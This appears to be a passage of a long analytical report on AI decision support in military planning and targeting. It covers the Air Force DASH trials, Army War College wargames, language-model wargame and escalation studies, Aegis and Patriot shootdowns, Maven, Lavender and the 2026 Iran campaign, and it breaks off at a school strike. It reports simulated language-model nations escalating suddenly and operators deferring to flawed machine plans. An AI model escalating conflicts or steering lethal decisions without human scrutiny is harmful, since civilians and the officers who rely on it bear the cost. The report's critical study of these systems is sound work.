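In DASH-1, held in April 2025, crews had to decide what they could and should do about something on the battlefield, such as attack, rescue or resupply it. Four companies and a team of military programmers built tools for the American and Canadian crews, who worked through one combat scenario without the tools and then a similar one with them. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an article by the Air Force's public affairs staff, gives the initial results. With the tools, average decision time fell seven-fold. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the people had alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error". Because the crews always used the tools second, practice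 may explain some of the gain.

DASH-2, held in July, dealt with the choice of weapon. Six companies and a military team took part. When a task arrived, the software displayed a ranked list of options, often with reasons. The options included aircraft, Army missile-defence batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber capabilities. According to Major General Robert Claude, people using traditional methods produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense calculated in *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that the software was about 400 times as fast per plan.

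Some of those plans would have failed. Claude said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the software might, for example, pick a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy weather. Such a plan doesn't look absurd, so an officer has to know both the weapon and the forecast to reject it. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) was more positive. It put the software's accuracy on par with people's and estimated that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

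In DASH-3, held in September, people and software had to produce complete plans. A plan to send a bomber, for example, also needed correctly timed refuelling, surveillance, cyber support and suppression of enemy air defences. Seven teams built tools, and British operators joined the Americans and Canadians. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were "viable and tactically valid". The best software took under a minute, and 97% of its plans met that standard, according to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The organisers saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output.

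### The trials of 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force linked the three steps in a larger trial called MASH. One tool recommended what to do about a target, a second ranked the capabilities that could do it, and a third added the supporting forces. Each chain used tools from different companies, and software from the Air Force's research laboratory passed data between them. Space Force personnel joined the crews.

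In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that one task had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that with the tool they completed five or six. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the trials, said that the analysis was still under way but that early trends resembled the previous results. The official account, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026), mentions a "remarkable increase" in the volume and quality of plans during the second week, but gives no viability figures. By then the programmers had improved the tools and the operators had practised with them, so either could explain the increase.

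Errors build up when tools are linked. If each of three tools is right 90% of the time, their errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the whole chain is right only 73% of the time (0.9³). The Air Force's model has 13 steps between a problem and an executable plan, and generating courses of action is one of them. Even at 97% per step, 13 independent steps would all be right only 67% of the time. People could catch errors between steps, but each check would use up some of the time the software had saved.

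The next DASH took place in July 2026, according to a photograph caption in Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*, and the Air Force reported on it in September. A Space Force officer led a mixed crew, which made baseline runs and then runs with the companies' tools. Software measured each run as it happened. The scenarios included changes to the rules of engagement partway through. Henley's official account of the same title again gives no figures for speed or viability. Ohlund said the trials were moving towards ambiguous problems in which "there is no perfect answer". Such problems are closer to a commander's real work, but plans for them will be harder to mark as simply viable or not.

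### The comparison nobody published

The centaur claim is that people with software outperform both people alone and software alone, or T > max(H, M). To test it, the Air Force would have to score all three on the same kind of problem. The table lists what it has published about each.

| Trial | People alone | Software alone | People with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | Baseline time | Errors on par with people's | Seven times faster |
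| DASH-2, July 2025 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds; one tool about 70% valid | Tested, but no separate accuracy score |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | About 19 minutes; 48% viable | Best tool under 1 minute; 97% viable | No score |
| MASH, May 2026 | 50–60 minutes per task (one officer's estimate) | No figures | Five or six tasks in the same time (same officer) |
| DASH, July 2026 | Baseline runs, no figures | No figures | Tested, no figures |

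None of these accounts gives a score comparing a person who checks the software's plans with the software working alone. DASH-1 supports the claim that teams outperform humans alone (T > H) on speed, and DASH-3 supports the claim that machines outperform humans alone (M > H). If the best tool produced viable plans 97% of the time, a crew's edits could have raised or lowered that figure. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions" that gave the crew a starting point. This suggests that the operators improved the software's plans, at least by their own standards, but the Air Force published no score for the edited versions.

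Organisers could make the missing comparison within the current trial format, in which crews already make runs with and without the tools. They could save each plan both as the software first produced it and as the crew submitted it, then have the same judges mark both versions without knowing which was which. They would also need to record how long the crew spent on its changes.

The 97% and 48% figures also compare the best machine with a typical person. With seven tools in the trial, one was likely to do well partly by luck. For example, if each tool produced 30 plans and each plan had an 85% chance of being viable, the top score would average about 93% by luck alone. The Air Force did not publish the tools' average score or the best crew's score, either of which would allow a fairer comparison.

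People also did much of the winning tool's work before timing began. Operators and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including the commander's intent and spreadsheets of missiles and jammers. Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* that the company behind the 97% score had reformatted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. As in freestyle chess, human preparation contributed to a result that appears to be the machine's alone. The figure of under a minute excludes this preparation, which someone in a real headquarters would have to repeat whenever the data changed.

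The same interview gives reasons why the people did badly. The organisers deliberately set problems outside the operators' normal training and put them under stress. One junior participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews also worked with unclassified substitutes for their usual systems and data, and they forgot or misremembered parts of the briefing. Ohlund remarked that "the computer does not forget", and this is a real advantage because crews in war will also face unfamiliar problems and too much to read. But the 48% figure is a poor guide to how trained staffs perform at their usual work.

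Weather was easier for the software than it would be in war. The simulation could not fully include it, so the organisers used "white carding", in which a person announces effects such as a closed airfield or a delay. Because this tells the planner what the weather has done, it does not test whether software can work out from a forecast that an infrared sensor will fail. Failure to do this was the error Claude described after DASH-2. The squadron's commander said in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* that weather was an important part of DASH-3, while Ohlund said it was not a primary focus. Either way, the 97% figure does not show that the later tools had solved the earlier problem.

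### Who decides that a plan is viable

The Air Force set the problems in DASH-3, chose the companies and judged the plans itself. Its published accounts contain no definition of "viable and tactically valid", no count of the plans and no information on whether the judges knew which plans came from software. In MASH the operators acted as "expert evaluators", while the developers sat behind them and made the changes they asked for. This is a sensible way to improve software, but the operators were hardly independent judges of a tool they had helped to shape for two weeks.

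Even independent experts can disagree about military plans. Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026), in *MA-Bench*, asked four qualified military planners to mark the same 190 items from documents written by language models. Each item was a narrow pass-or-fail question, such as whether the document drew a particular distinction. The planners' agreement was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They split evenly on 26 items. Whether an entire plan is viable is a broader question, so a different panel could have given the DASH-3 plans noticeably different scores.

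A different panel would probably not reverse a 49-percentage-point gap, provided the judges treated both kinds of plan alike. But testing for viability only rules out plans that could not work. It does not show which of the others would succeed against an enemy who reacts. Software that produced a hundred mediocre but feasible plans would score 100%, compared with 50% for a staff that produced one excellent plan and one unworkable one.

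### The checking bottleneck

Claude expected that, for the foreseeable future, people would keep checking whether the software's plans were viable. The software made ten plans in eight seconds, but if an officer needs two minutes to check each one, the review takes 20 minutes. That is longer than the 16 minutes the DASH-2 staff needed to write three plans from scratch.

The software is still faster per plan. The staff took about 5.3 minutes for each plan it wrote, compared with about two minutes for a machine-made plan that someone has checked, so the process is less than three times as fast, rather than 400 times. Human plans need checking too, as the 48% in DASH-3 shows. If that also takes two minutes, the advantage rises to nearly four times. Published figures that include people's time are of a similar order, such as the seven-fold gain in DASH-1 and Sochia's five or six tasks in place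 of one. These gains are far smaller than those in the software's own speed.

Two companies in DASH-2 each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. At two minutes per solution, one person would need 200 hours to check one company's output. Instead, the tools rank the solutions and the officer looks at the top few. Ohlund describes the next stage as putting the human "on the loop", meaning that the computer triages, prioritises and sequences the recommendations and the human makes the final decisions. By the usual definition that person is still in the loop, but they choose from the top of a list sorted by software. If the ranking ignores cloud, a plan that uses an infrared weapon unsuited to the weather may well come first.

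An officer who needs only one workable plan can stop at the first that passes. If 70% of plans are viable and their faults are unrelated, finding a viable one takes an average of 1.4 checks, or just under three minutes. If 97% are viable, it takes barely more than one check on average. Checking is therefore the biggest bottleneck when a commander wants to compare many options, which is the benefit the Air Force emphasises most.

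A surplus of plans also changes the earlier result about overrides. When a machine made one recommendation at a time, an officer who wrongly rejected it had made a wrong decision. With other plans waiting, the officer moves on to the next one and loses two minutes. Let v be the share of plans that are viable, c the share of unworkable plans that the officer catches, and f the share of viable plans that the officer wrongly rejects. The share of accepted plans that are viable is

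v(1 − f) / [v(1 − f) + (1 − v)(1 − c)].

The officer in the earlier table caught 60% of errors but changed 5% of right answers to wrong ones, which lowered accuracy from the machine's 97% to about 94%. If the same officer can reject a plan and consider another, 98.7% of the accepted plans are viable. This is a stronger argument for centaurs in planning than any of the published DASH results, but it depends on having time for a second check and on the plans failing for different reasons. If the software has ignored cloud cover, all ten plans may rely on infrared weapons, and an officer who notices and rejects them all is left without a plan.

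The value of c is also in doubt. DASH-2 deliberately included weapons from other services, and Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of them. He welcomed software that suggested options he would not have considered, such as using a satellite instead of sending a surveillance aircraft into danger. Yet he is least able to check these unfamiliar options. Two minutes may be enough to examine a familiar airstrike, but not a plan that combines a destroyer, a satellite and a cyber attack.

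Software could do some of the checking. *IFPV* proposes a system that interprets the commander's intent, drafts plans and tests them against a simulated enemy before anyone sees them. *IFPV* (2026) reports that the system raised mission success by 19.4% and cut average operational cost by 41.7% compared with asking a language model for a plan in a single step. An officer who received only plans that had passed such a test would have fewer to reject. But a simulation can catch only faults that arise under the conditions its designers modelled. The DASH simulation did not fully represent weather, so tests in it could easily have missed the problem of the infrared weapon and the cloud.

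### Two games at the Army War College

The Army War College, which educates senior officers, ran two games in July 2025 that show what can go wrong when people use software to plan. The players used Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran the language model GPT-4o. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) describe the games in *AI Command and Staff* to support their argument against handing staff work to machines. They call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential", and it consists of the organisers' stories about particular groups of players.

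On 18 July, officers on a course for the staffs of large Army headquarters played a game set in the Pacific. The organisers at first discouraged one team from using Donovan because of problems in earlier games. As soon as they allowed it, the team asked Donovan for a plan. The plan looked sound but did not account for resource limits. The players realised this about 30 minutes into the game, yet one of them still deferred to Donovan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the team nearly lost the game because it was slow to change course.

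They attribute this to anchoring and automation bias. The remark illustrates both vividly, but one player made it, and the team did eventually find the fault. Players also anchor on plans that a confident colleague suggests, so to show that the machine made things worse, the organisers would have needed similar teams working without it, or with the same flawed plan from a human adviser. The game does suggest that making people wait before they consult a machine is not enough to prevent anchoring, though this team may not have settled on its own plan before asking.

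In the other game, on 1 July, students training as Army strategists had to develop American policy after a Chinese cyber attack. Their final proposal was much less aggressive than the model's first recommendation. Taiwan did not come up in the students' discussion or the model's output, and it was not in the scenario or the students' papers. Afterwards, the lead facilitator observed that student proposals had stopped addressing Taiwan since it had become less prominent in the news.

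Wilcox and Metcalf argue that the model could not have raised Taiwan because language models reason only from patterns in past data. Command, they say, requires abductive reasoning, which they describe as drawing inferences about problems that have no precedent. The game is weak evidence for this. Taiwan is a familiar consideration in a crisis between the United States and China, and GPT-4o's training data must have contained a great deal about it. The students, who can reason abductively, also missed it. A simpler explanation is that the scenario and papers directed everyone's attention elsewhere, and the model followed the material it received. The facilitator noticed the omission because he had information from watching earlier classes that neither the students nor the model was using.

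The kind of checker discussed above would find this failure very hard to catch. An officer who spends two minutes reading a plan may notice a bad choice of weapon, but needs a separate idea of what the plan should contain to notice that a country is missing.

### Experts and language models on the same problems

Controlled comparisons between expert players and language models predate these games. For *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 people with national security backgrounds and organised them into 48 teams. Each team advised the President during a fictional crisis in which Chinese militia vessels confronted an American aircraft carrier group near the Taiwan Strait. In the first move, the players recommended a response and set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, they decided what to do after the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese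 casualties. The researchers then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate teams of players in the same scenario.

The game offered 21 possible actions. For 16 of them, how often GPT-3.5 chose the action did not differ significantly from how often the experts did. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models resembled the experts less. Lamparth and colleagues designed the game to have no best action, so it can compare the tendencies of people and models but cannot show which played better. People and models played separately, so the game did not test human-machine teams.

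The simulated discussions differed from real ones more than the simulated choices did. The simulated players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the researchers told the models that the players had to reach agreement through discussion. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony". A staff that asked one of these models to simulate a debate among advisers would therefore have seen little disagreement. Describing every player on a team as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to the actions chosen, but longer discussions made the simulated teams more aggressive.

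Other researchers ran simulations without human players. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), eight simulated nations, all run by the same language model, chose from a fixed list of actions over 14 turns, and the researchers scored how far they escalated. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that all five models tested were prone to sudden escalation, and that the worst was the only one not trained on human feedback. Without a human comparison, these results cannot show that models escalate more than people would. The models in both studies are also very old by late 2026. Lamparth and colleagues expected better models to produce less farcical discussions.

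By 2026, researchers were testing newer models on the quality of their analysis. *MA-Bench* covers mission analysis, in which a staff reads its orders and intelligence and defines the problem before anyone proposes a plan. Each of its ten invented crises comes with ten to twelve documents that are incomplete and sometimes contradict each other. Military planners wrote 1,257 requirements for a good analysis, including mistakes to avoid, and another language model graded the answers against them. The best of the twenty models tested, Muse Spark 1.3, met 62% of the requirements.

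The models were better at finding facts than at drawing conclusions from them. Across all of the main runs, they included 58% of the required points that a single document stated outright, 49% of those they had to assemble from several facts, and 33% of those they had to infer. They did worst at identifying what a commander would still need to know before deciding, at 31%. About 60% of the missing points were plain omissions, so an analysis could lack a conclusion that the staff needed even if every sentence in it was true. In one scenario, where an American force has to protect Cuban civilians, an analysis by Claude Opus 5 listed the Cuban regime's weaknesses and separately recommended publishing evidence of its killings, but never explained how protecting civilians would itself weaken the regime.

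This makes the Taiwan story more credible, at least as an example of a common kind of failure. But Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had no human analyses to compare with the models', because writing one takes a planning team a week or more. Human staffs might score below 62%, or they might miss different points, in which case a combined team would do better than either. The researchers asked planners to grade the models' work but not to improve it, so this study also did not test the centaur claim.

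In November 2026 Eliahu Niewood, who directs the Air Force's studies and analysis office, said that the service would use the same AI tools in its wargames to explore American plans and to simulate the enemy's. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports that he acknowledged planners do not really know how to include the fog of war, even for their own side, and hoped that simulating commanders' personalities might help. The finding that simulated pacifists and sociopaths behaved alike is a reason for caution about that plan. Newer models may play characters more convincingly, but the Air Force would need to check this before trusting a victory over a simulated Chinese general.

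### Why trials and games point different ways

The trials and the games tested different kinds of work. DASH gave its software a defined problem, a list of available forces and a statement of the commander's intent. Once the company had prepared the data, the remaining task was to search a huge number of combinations for those that met the requirements, which computers do well. The strategists at the War College had to decide for themselves which considerations mattered. In Goldfarb and Lindsay's terms, this was judgement, much of which DASH had supplied in advance.

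The software also differed. Companies built the DASH tools for one step of one process and tuned them with the operators for up to two weeks. The War College players used a general-purpose language model that was more than a year old. A newer model, or a tool that checked every plan against a list of resources, might avoid some of the failures that Wilcox and Metcalf describe.

The DASH-3 organisers scored the plans, while Wilcox and Metcalf watched the participants. Both could be right, because software that produces viable plans 97% of the time can still have users who defer to it the other 3% of the time. A crew in a two-week trial, with developers sitting behind it asking for criticism, is also more likely to look for faults than officers trying to win a game or a war.

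Most of the DASH results come from the Air Force's own public affairs writers or from the officers who run the trials, and Wilcox and Metcalf were defending mission command against automation, so neither group was neutral. Wilcox had also written more hopefully about a different system. In War Room (2024), the War College's online journal, he and William Barry, who had developed an AI adviser, described trying it in a seminar. An instructor asked it for three lessons from the day's class, wrote them down, and then saw that it had missed two principles and that another point needed clarifying. Barry and Wilcox thought this gave the class a deeper understanding than it could have reached without the machine. The adviser's incomplete answer prompted the instructor to think further. Unlike the player who stopped thinking when given Donovan's flawed plan, the instructor already knew the subject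 and was under no pressure to act on the answer.

In both DASH-2 and the War College game, a machine proposed a plausible plan that ignored a constraint. The DASH-2 plan called for an infrared weapon in cloud, and the War College plan for the Pacific exceeded its resources. Evaluators found the DASH-2 fault after the run, when it could no longer do any harm, but the War College players had been acting on their plan for half an hour before they found its fault.

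## Systems used in war, from Aegis and Patriot to Maven

The War College players had half an hour to discover that their plan would fail, but an air-defence crew may have one minute to catch a mistake that can kill hundreds of people. Inquiries into disasters in 1988 and 2003 recorded in unusual detail what the machines displayed and what their operators did. Much less is publicly known about the targeting software that Israel used in Gaza and the United States used against Iran in 2026.

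### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air passenger jet took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's military also used. The Vincennes had Aegis, a combat system that links a powerful radar to computers and missiles. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

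Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony for the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). Aegis had tracked the airliner accurately but could not identify aircraft types, which was the crew's job. Their regional headquarters had told them to treat every aircraft coming from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy".

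The F-14 label came from identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which a warship sends a radio query and an aircraft's transponder replies with a code. Early in the flight, an operator received a code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. It probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the operator had aimed the query at the airfield and the equipment did not automatically follow the departing airliner. The main Aegis radar system received only a different code in a mode that airliners use. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else in the ship's combat information centre questioned the label.

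The crew also got the altitude wrong. The airliner was climbing steadily, as small readouts at the operators' consoles showed. In the last half-minute before the decision to fire, a sailor began calling out that it was descending towards the ship. The officer in charge of air defence passed this on to the captain, Will Rogers, without checking the readout in front of him. He later said of the people reporting to him, "I had no reason to doubt them." The large screens Rogers was watching could not show altitude in real time.

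Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first detection and the decision to fire. Rogers, who was also directing the gun battle, learned of the aircraft about four minutes before he decided and had less than a minute to make the decision. Navy medical specialists suggested that the crew had suffered from "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect a particular event misread information that does not fit it. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday, and Iranian F-14s had recently moved to Bandar Abbas.

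*Machine Failing* (2024), an article about software and military accidents, puts more of the blame on design. In the 1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had served on ships with forerunners of Aegis, urged his employer to add an indicator showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, but the company left it out. During combat, operators therefore had to compare altitude readings from different moments in their heads or on scratch paper.

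A change of track number may also explain the false reports. The Vincennes first tracked the airliner as 4474. The Aegis computer later switched to 4131, the number a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had given the same aircraft. It then reassigned 4474 to an American jet over the Gulf of Oman. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, Rogers asked for an update on 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the American jet. If this reconstruction is right, some of the crew were reading accurate data about the wrong aircraft because nothing had alerted them to the change.

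The captain of the Sides had meanwhile concluded from his own radar that the aircraft was an airliner. He did not pass this on because he assumed that Aegis gave the Vincennes a better picture than he had, an example of how people can defer too much even to a machine they are not operating.

### Patriot in Iraq

The US Army sent Patriot batteries to Iraq in 2003 to defend against ballistic missiles. The batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were protecting and probably destroyed every one. They also shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado, killing both crew members, and about a week later another hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. Between these incidents, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired on it, but nobody was hurt.

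The Vincennes crew misread correct information from their computer, but in the Patriot shootdowns the computer itself misclassified the aircraft. It labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 a ballistic missile. *Machine Failing* gives a likely cause for the F/A-18 error. When several Patriot radars close together tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could create "ghost tracks" that looked like ballistic missiles. The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

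The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of Pentagon advisers, found that Patriot's identification friend or foe (IFF) had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Patriot batteries also had weak links to other radars and headquarters, so crews could rarely check a track against anyone else's data. The operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained crews to trust the software. This would have suited a heavy missile attack, but there were nine missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights over Iraq.

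That ratio affects how much a crew should trust an alarm. Suppose the software recognised all nine missiles and mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. About four of its 13 alarms would be false, and a crew that fired at every alarm would be reckless. If the enemy had fired 900 missiles instead, fewer than one in 200 of the same software's alarms would be false, and firing at every alarm would be sensible.

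Patriot batteries mistakenly shot down two aircraft in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000, but the US Army Research Laboratory calculated that these errors made up 18% of the Patriots' engagements. A tester who measured how often the software misclassified a passing aircraft could therefore have reported near-perfect accuracy, even though pilots had good reason to fear flying near a battery.

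After the Tornado's loss, the Army introduced safety measures to put humans firmly in control, but Breaking Defense notes that a battery still shot down the F/A-18. The crew had more authority but no better way to recognise a false track. The Defense Science Board also recommended more operator control, but together with new displays, software and training.

### How the Navy and the Army ran similar systems

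Aegis and Patriot offer their operators similar choices. Operators can identify each radar track themselves or let the system do it. The system can then alert them to a threat and wait for them to fire, or fire by itself unless someone stops it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that the US Navy, which runs Aegis, and the US Army, which runs Patriot, nevertheless taught their crews opposite habits.

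Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode. Critics said that Patriot training consisted of rote drills and gave crews little practice in judgement. In at least one of the shootdowns, the battery was in semi-automatic mode, so a person had to confirm the engagement and did. The Navy assigned several officers and sailors to identify each track, even when Aegis could do it automatically, and warned them that the equipment might malfunction. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army built in a bias towards the machine and the Navy a bias towards people.

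The contrast is useful, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The Navy manual that Kahn and colleagues quote dates from 1991, three years after the Vincennes disaster, and it leaves crews little room for independent judgment. It tells them to assume that an aircraft is an enemy if it does not return the correct IFF code and time is short. Kahn and colleagues also write that Aegis had identified the airliner as civilian, which would mean the crew simply refused to believe the system. The official investigation contradicts this. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable" of identifying the type of aircraft.

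In both crews, the person passing on the information did not check it against another source. The Patriot operators accepted the software's label, and the air-defence officer on the Vincennes accepted a colleague's shout. A staff that distrusts computers can still repeat a false report quickly if its members trust one another.

Scharre considers the Patriot shootdowns normal accidents, the kind that Perrow thought inevitable in such systems. *Machine Failing* accepts this for the ghost tracks, which would have been hard to foresee, but not for the IFF failures, which both pilots and operators already knew about. It traces the IFF failures to a development process in which soldiers could comment on the software only when it was nearly finished and too expensive to redesign. The Army Research Laboratory reached a similar view. It set out to study whether Patriot operators had been alert enough,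 but widened its review to 20 years of the system's history and warned against blaming the operators too much.

Training alone may not fix such a team. Better drills might have made the air-defence officer look at his readout, but the captain's screen would still have had no climb-or-descend indicator.

### The Maven exercises

Robert Work, who had promoted centaurs to the Pentagon in 2015, signed the memo that founded Project Maven in 2017. Its best-known product is the Maven Smart System, the targeting platform that would mark the missile launcher with a yellow box. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps developed much of it through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers practised finding, checking and ranking targets and assigning them to units, first in simulations and eventually with live fire, while programmers revised the software in 90-day cycles. Once, soldiers noticed that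 a change in the weather had made an algorithm less accurate and worked with its developers to improve it. Aegis operators had no similar chance to improve their software in the 1970s, when the Navy's review of the requirements ended in a single meeting of a few hours.

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a CSET study based on interviews with the people involved, reports that in the exercises the corps used about 20 staff to match the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. This comparison is the most frequently repeated figure about the system.

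This compares how many people two organisations needed to reach a similar output. Probasco does not define "performance", describe how anyone measured it or give an error rate for either cell. General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project, judged its progress by targeting efficiency. A cell that processed targets as fast as its predecessor but made twice as many mistakes could still have matched it on that measure.

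The conditions also differed, since the 2003 cell was fighting a war and the corps was running an exercise. Communications and satellites improved greatly over the two decades between them, so some of the saving in staff would have come without AI. The count of 20 also excludes the programmers at the 21 or more companies that built and maintained the software. If the figure is accurate, it is strong evidence that software lets a small staff do the work of a large one, but it does not show whether the staff improved on the software.

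Pentagon data from 2024, which Air Force Times quotes from a Bloomberg report, put Maven's accuracy in identifying objects at about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. Laboratory experiments suggest that a team is promising here because the human is the stronger member. By the override formula, analysts who wrongly changed 5% of Maven's correct labels would have to correct just over two-thirds of its errors to beat the 84% they achieve alone. Nobody has published how accurate analysts were when working with Maven. CSIS describes large improvements since the Scarlet Dragon assessment, so the 60% figure may be badly out of date.

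The comparison also assumes that an analyst would otherwise have looked at the picture. According to CSIS, a Maxar executive estimated in 2022 that one person would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's satellite images. If nobody would ever watch the footage, people would find effectively none of the targets in it, so software that finds some is an improvement even if it makes many mistakes. The danger is that an officer may later treat a box the software drew on unreviewed footage as though an analyst had drawn it.

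According to Probasco, Army leaders want to make 1,000 high-quality targeting decisions an hour, including decisions not to strike. At that rate, a cell of 20 people would have a combined 72 seconds for each decision, or 36 seconds per person if two people checked each target.

### Israeli targeting software in Gaza

In April 2024, the Israeli magazine *+972* reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza, citing six unnamed intelligence officers. One officer said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man. Responsible Statecraft writes that about 10% of the people Lavender marked were not militants, and that the army largely disregarded this error rate.

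The army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described its information systems as tools for analysts, and said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it met the legal definition. Both accounts could be partly accurate, since officers under pressure may cut a required examination to 20 seconds. Outsiders cannot tell how common such short reviews were without the army's records.

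If the officers' account is right, the person in the loop could correct very few errors. At a 10% error rate, about 100 of every 1,000 names would be wrong. Checking the target's sex would catch a woman whom the system had linked to a militant's phone, but not a male relative, a man with the same name or a civil servant. Spending longer on the same file might not help either, unless the file contained evidence the software had not already used.

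The experiments that found no automation bias among Israeli personnel do not refute the accounts from Gaza. The participants made a few decisions for researchers, whereas the officers described a production line in the weeks after a massacre, with commanders demanding more targets. An officer in those conditions may approve a name because the organisation wants it approved, whether or not he trusts the software.

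### Operation Epic Fury

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The American campaign, Operation Epic Fury, was the largest wartime test of AI decision support so far, but most of what the public knows about the software comes from short official statements and unnamed sources.

US Central Command, which ran the campaign, said that it struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day and more than 13,000 by 9 April, an average of more than 300 a day, according to Vision of Humanity (2026). Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, praised the speed of AI tools and promised that humans would make the final decisions, but DefenseScoop noted that he did not name the systems. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials did name Maven and said that it had identified high-priority targets and helped to choose weapons.

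The most specific official claim is about protecting aircraft, not attacking targets. *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) reports that Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, told senators that a team had built a tool on the first day of the war to send aircrews and drone operators top-secret threat warnings. The tool converted the intelligence to a lower classification and delivered it in two to three seconds, work that took people 20 to 30 minutes. Conley described the humans as "on the loop" and said that data indicated the tool had "saved a lot of aircraft".

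The claim is plausible, because a warning that arrives half an hour late is of little use to a pilot. Conley's staff could measure the time saved directly, but the number of aircraft saved is an estimate of how many Iran would have hit without the warnings. Conley did not explain how his staff made that estimate.

Press accounts disagree about what the language model in Maven does. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) recounts a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command had used Anthropic's Claude for intelligence assessments, identifying targets and simulating battles. The Washington Post's sources said, according to a summary by Hvylya, that Maven with Claude had suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The New York Times (2026) wrote that Claude does not directly create targets but helps Maven and other software identify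 points of interest for intelligence officers.

These descriptions may refer to the same process, since an officer who receives a ranked list of "points of interest" with coordinates might reasonably call it a list of suggested targets. The distinction matters if officers had to build the case for each strike from scratch, but much less if they only had to confirm a case the software had assembled. No published account establishes which was normal.

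Other statements about Maven's importance are inferences. Al-Monitor (2026) said Maven "can be assumed" to have played a central role because of the pace of the strikes, but reported that the Pentagon and Palantir had declined to comment on how it performed. CSET's summary of its 2026 study of military decision support also relies on media reports for this point. CSIS says the first day's total was ten times what had been possible before Maven, but does not show the calculation.

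The pace of the strikes is also weak evidence of how long people spent checking each target. A thousand strikes in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but many teams were working at once, and planners could have prepared the opening targets weeks or years earlier. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and only 3% analysing it. If software did all the gathering, the same staff could in principle process 33 times as many targets without spending less time analysing each one.

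A tenfold gain is therefore compatible with careful review. CSIS also quotes an unnamed official's estimate that language models made targeting another five times faster. The same staff could achieve the combined fiftyfold gain only by spending less time on analysis or leaving some of it to the model. These are rough figures from people who supported the project, but they suggest that a headquarters should know when it is saving time on analysis and not only on data collection, where the savings are fairly harmless.

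### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The school's building had once been part of a military complex, and the rest of the site was still a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

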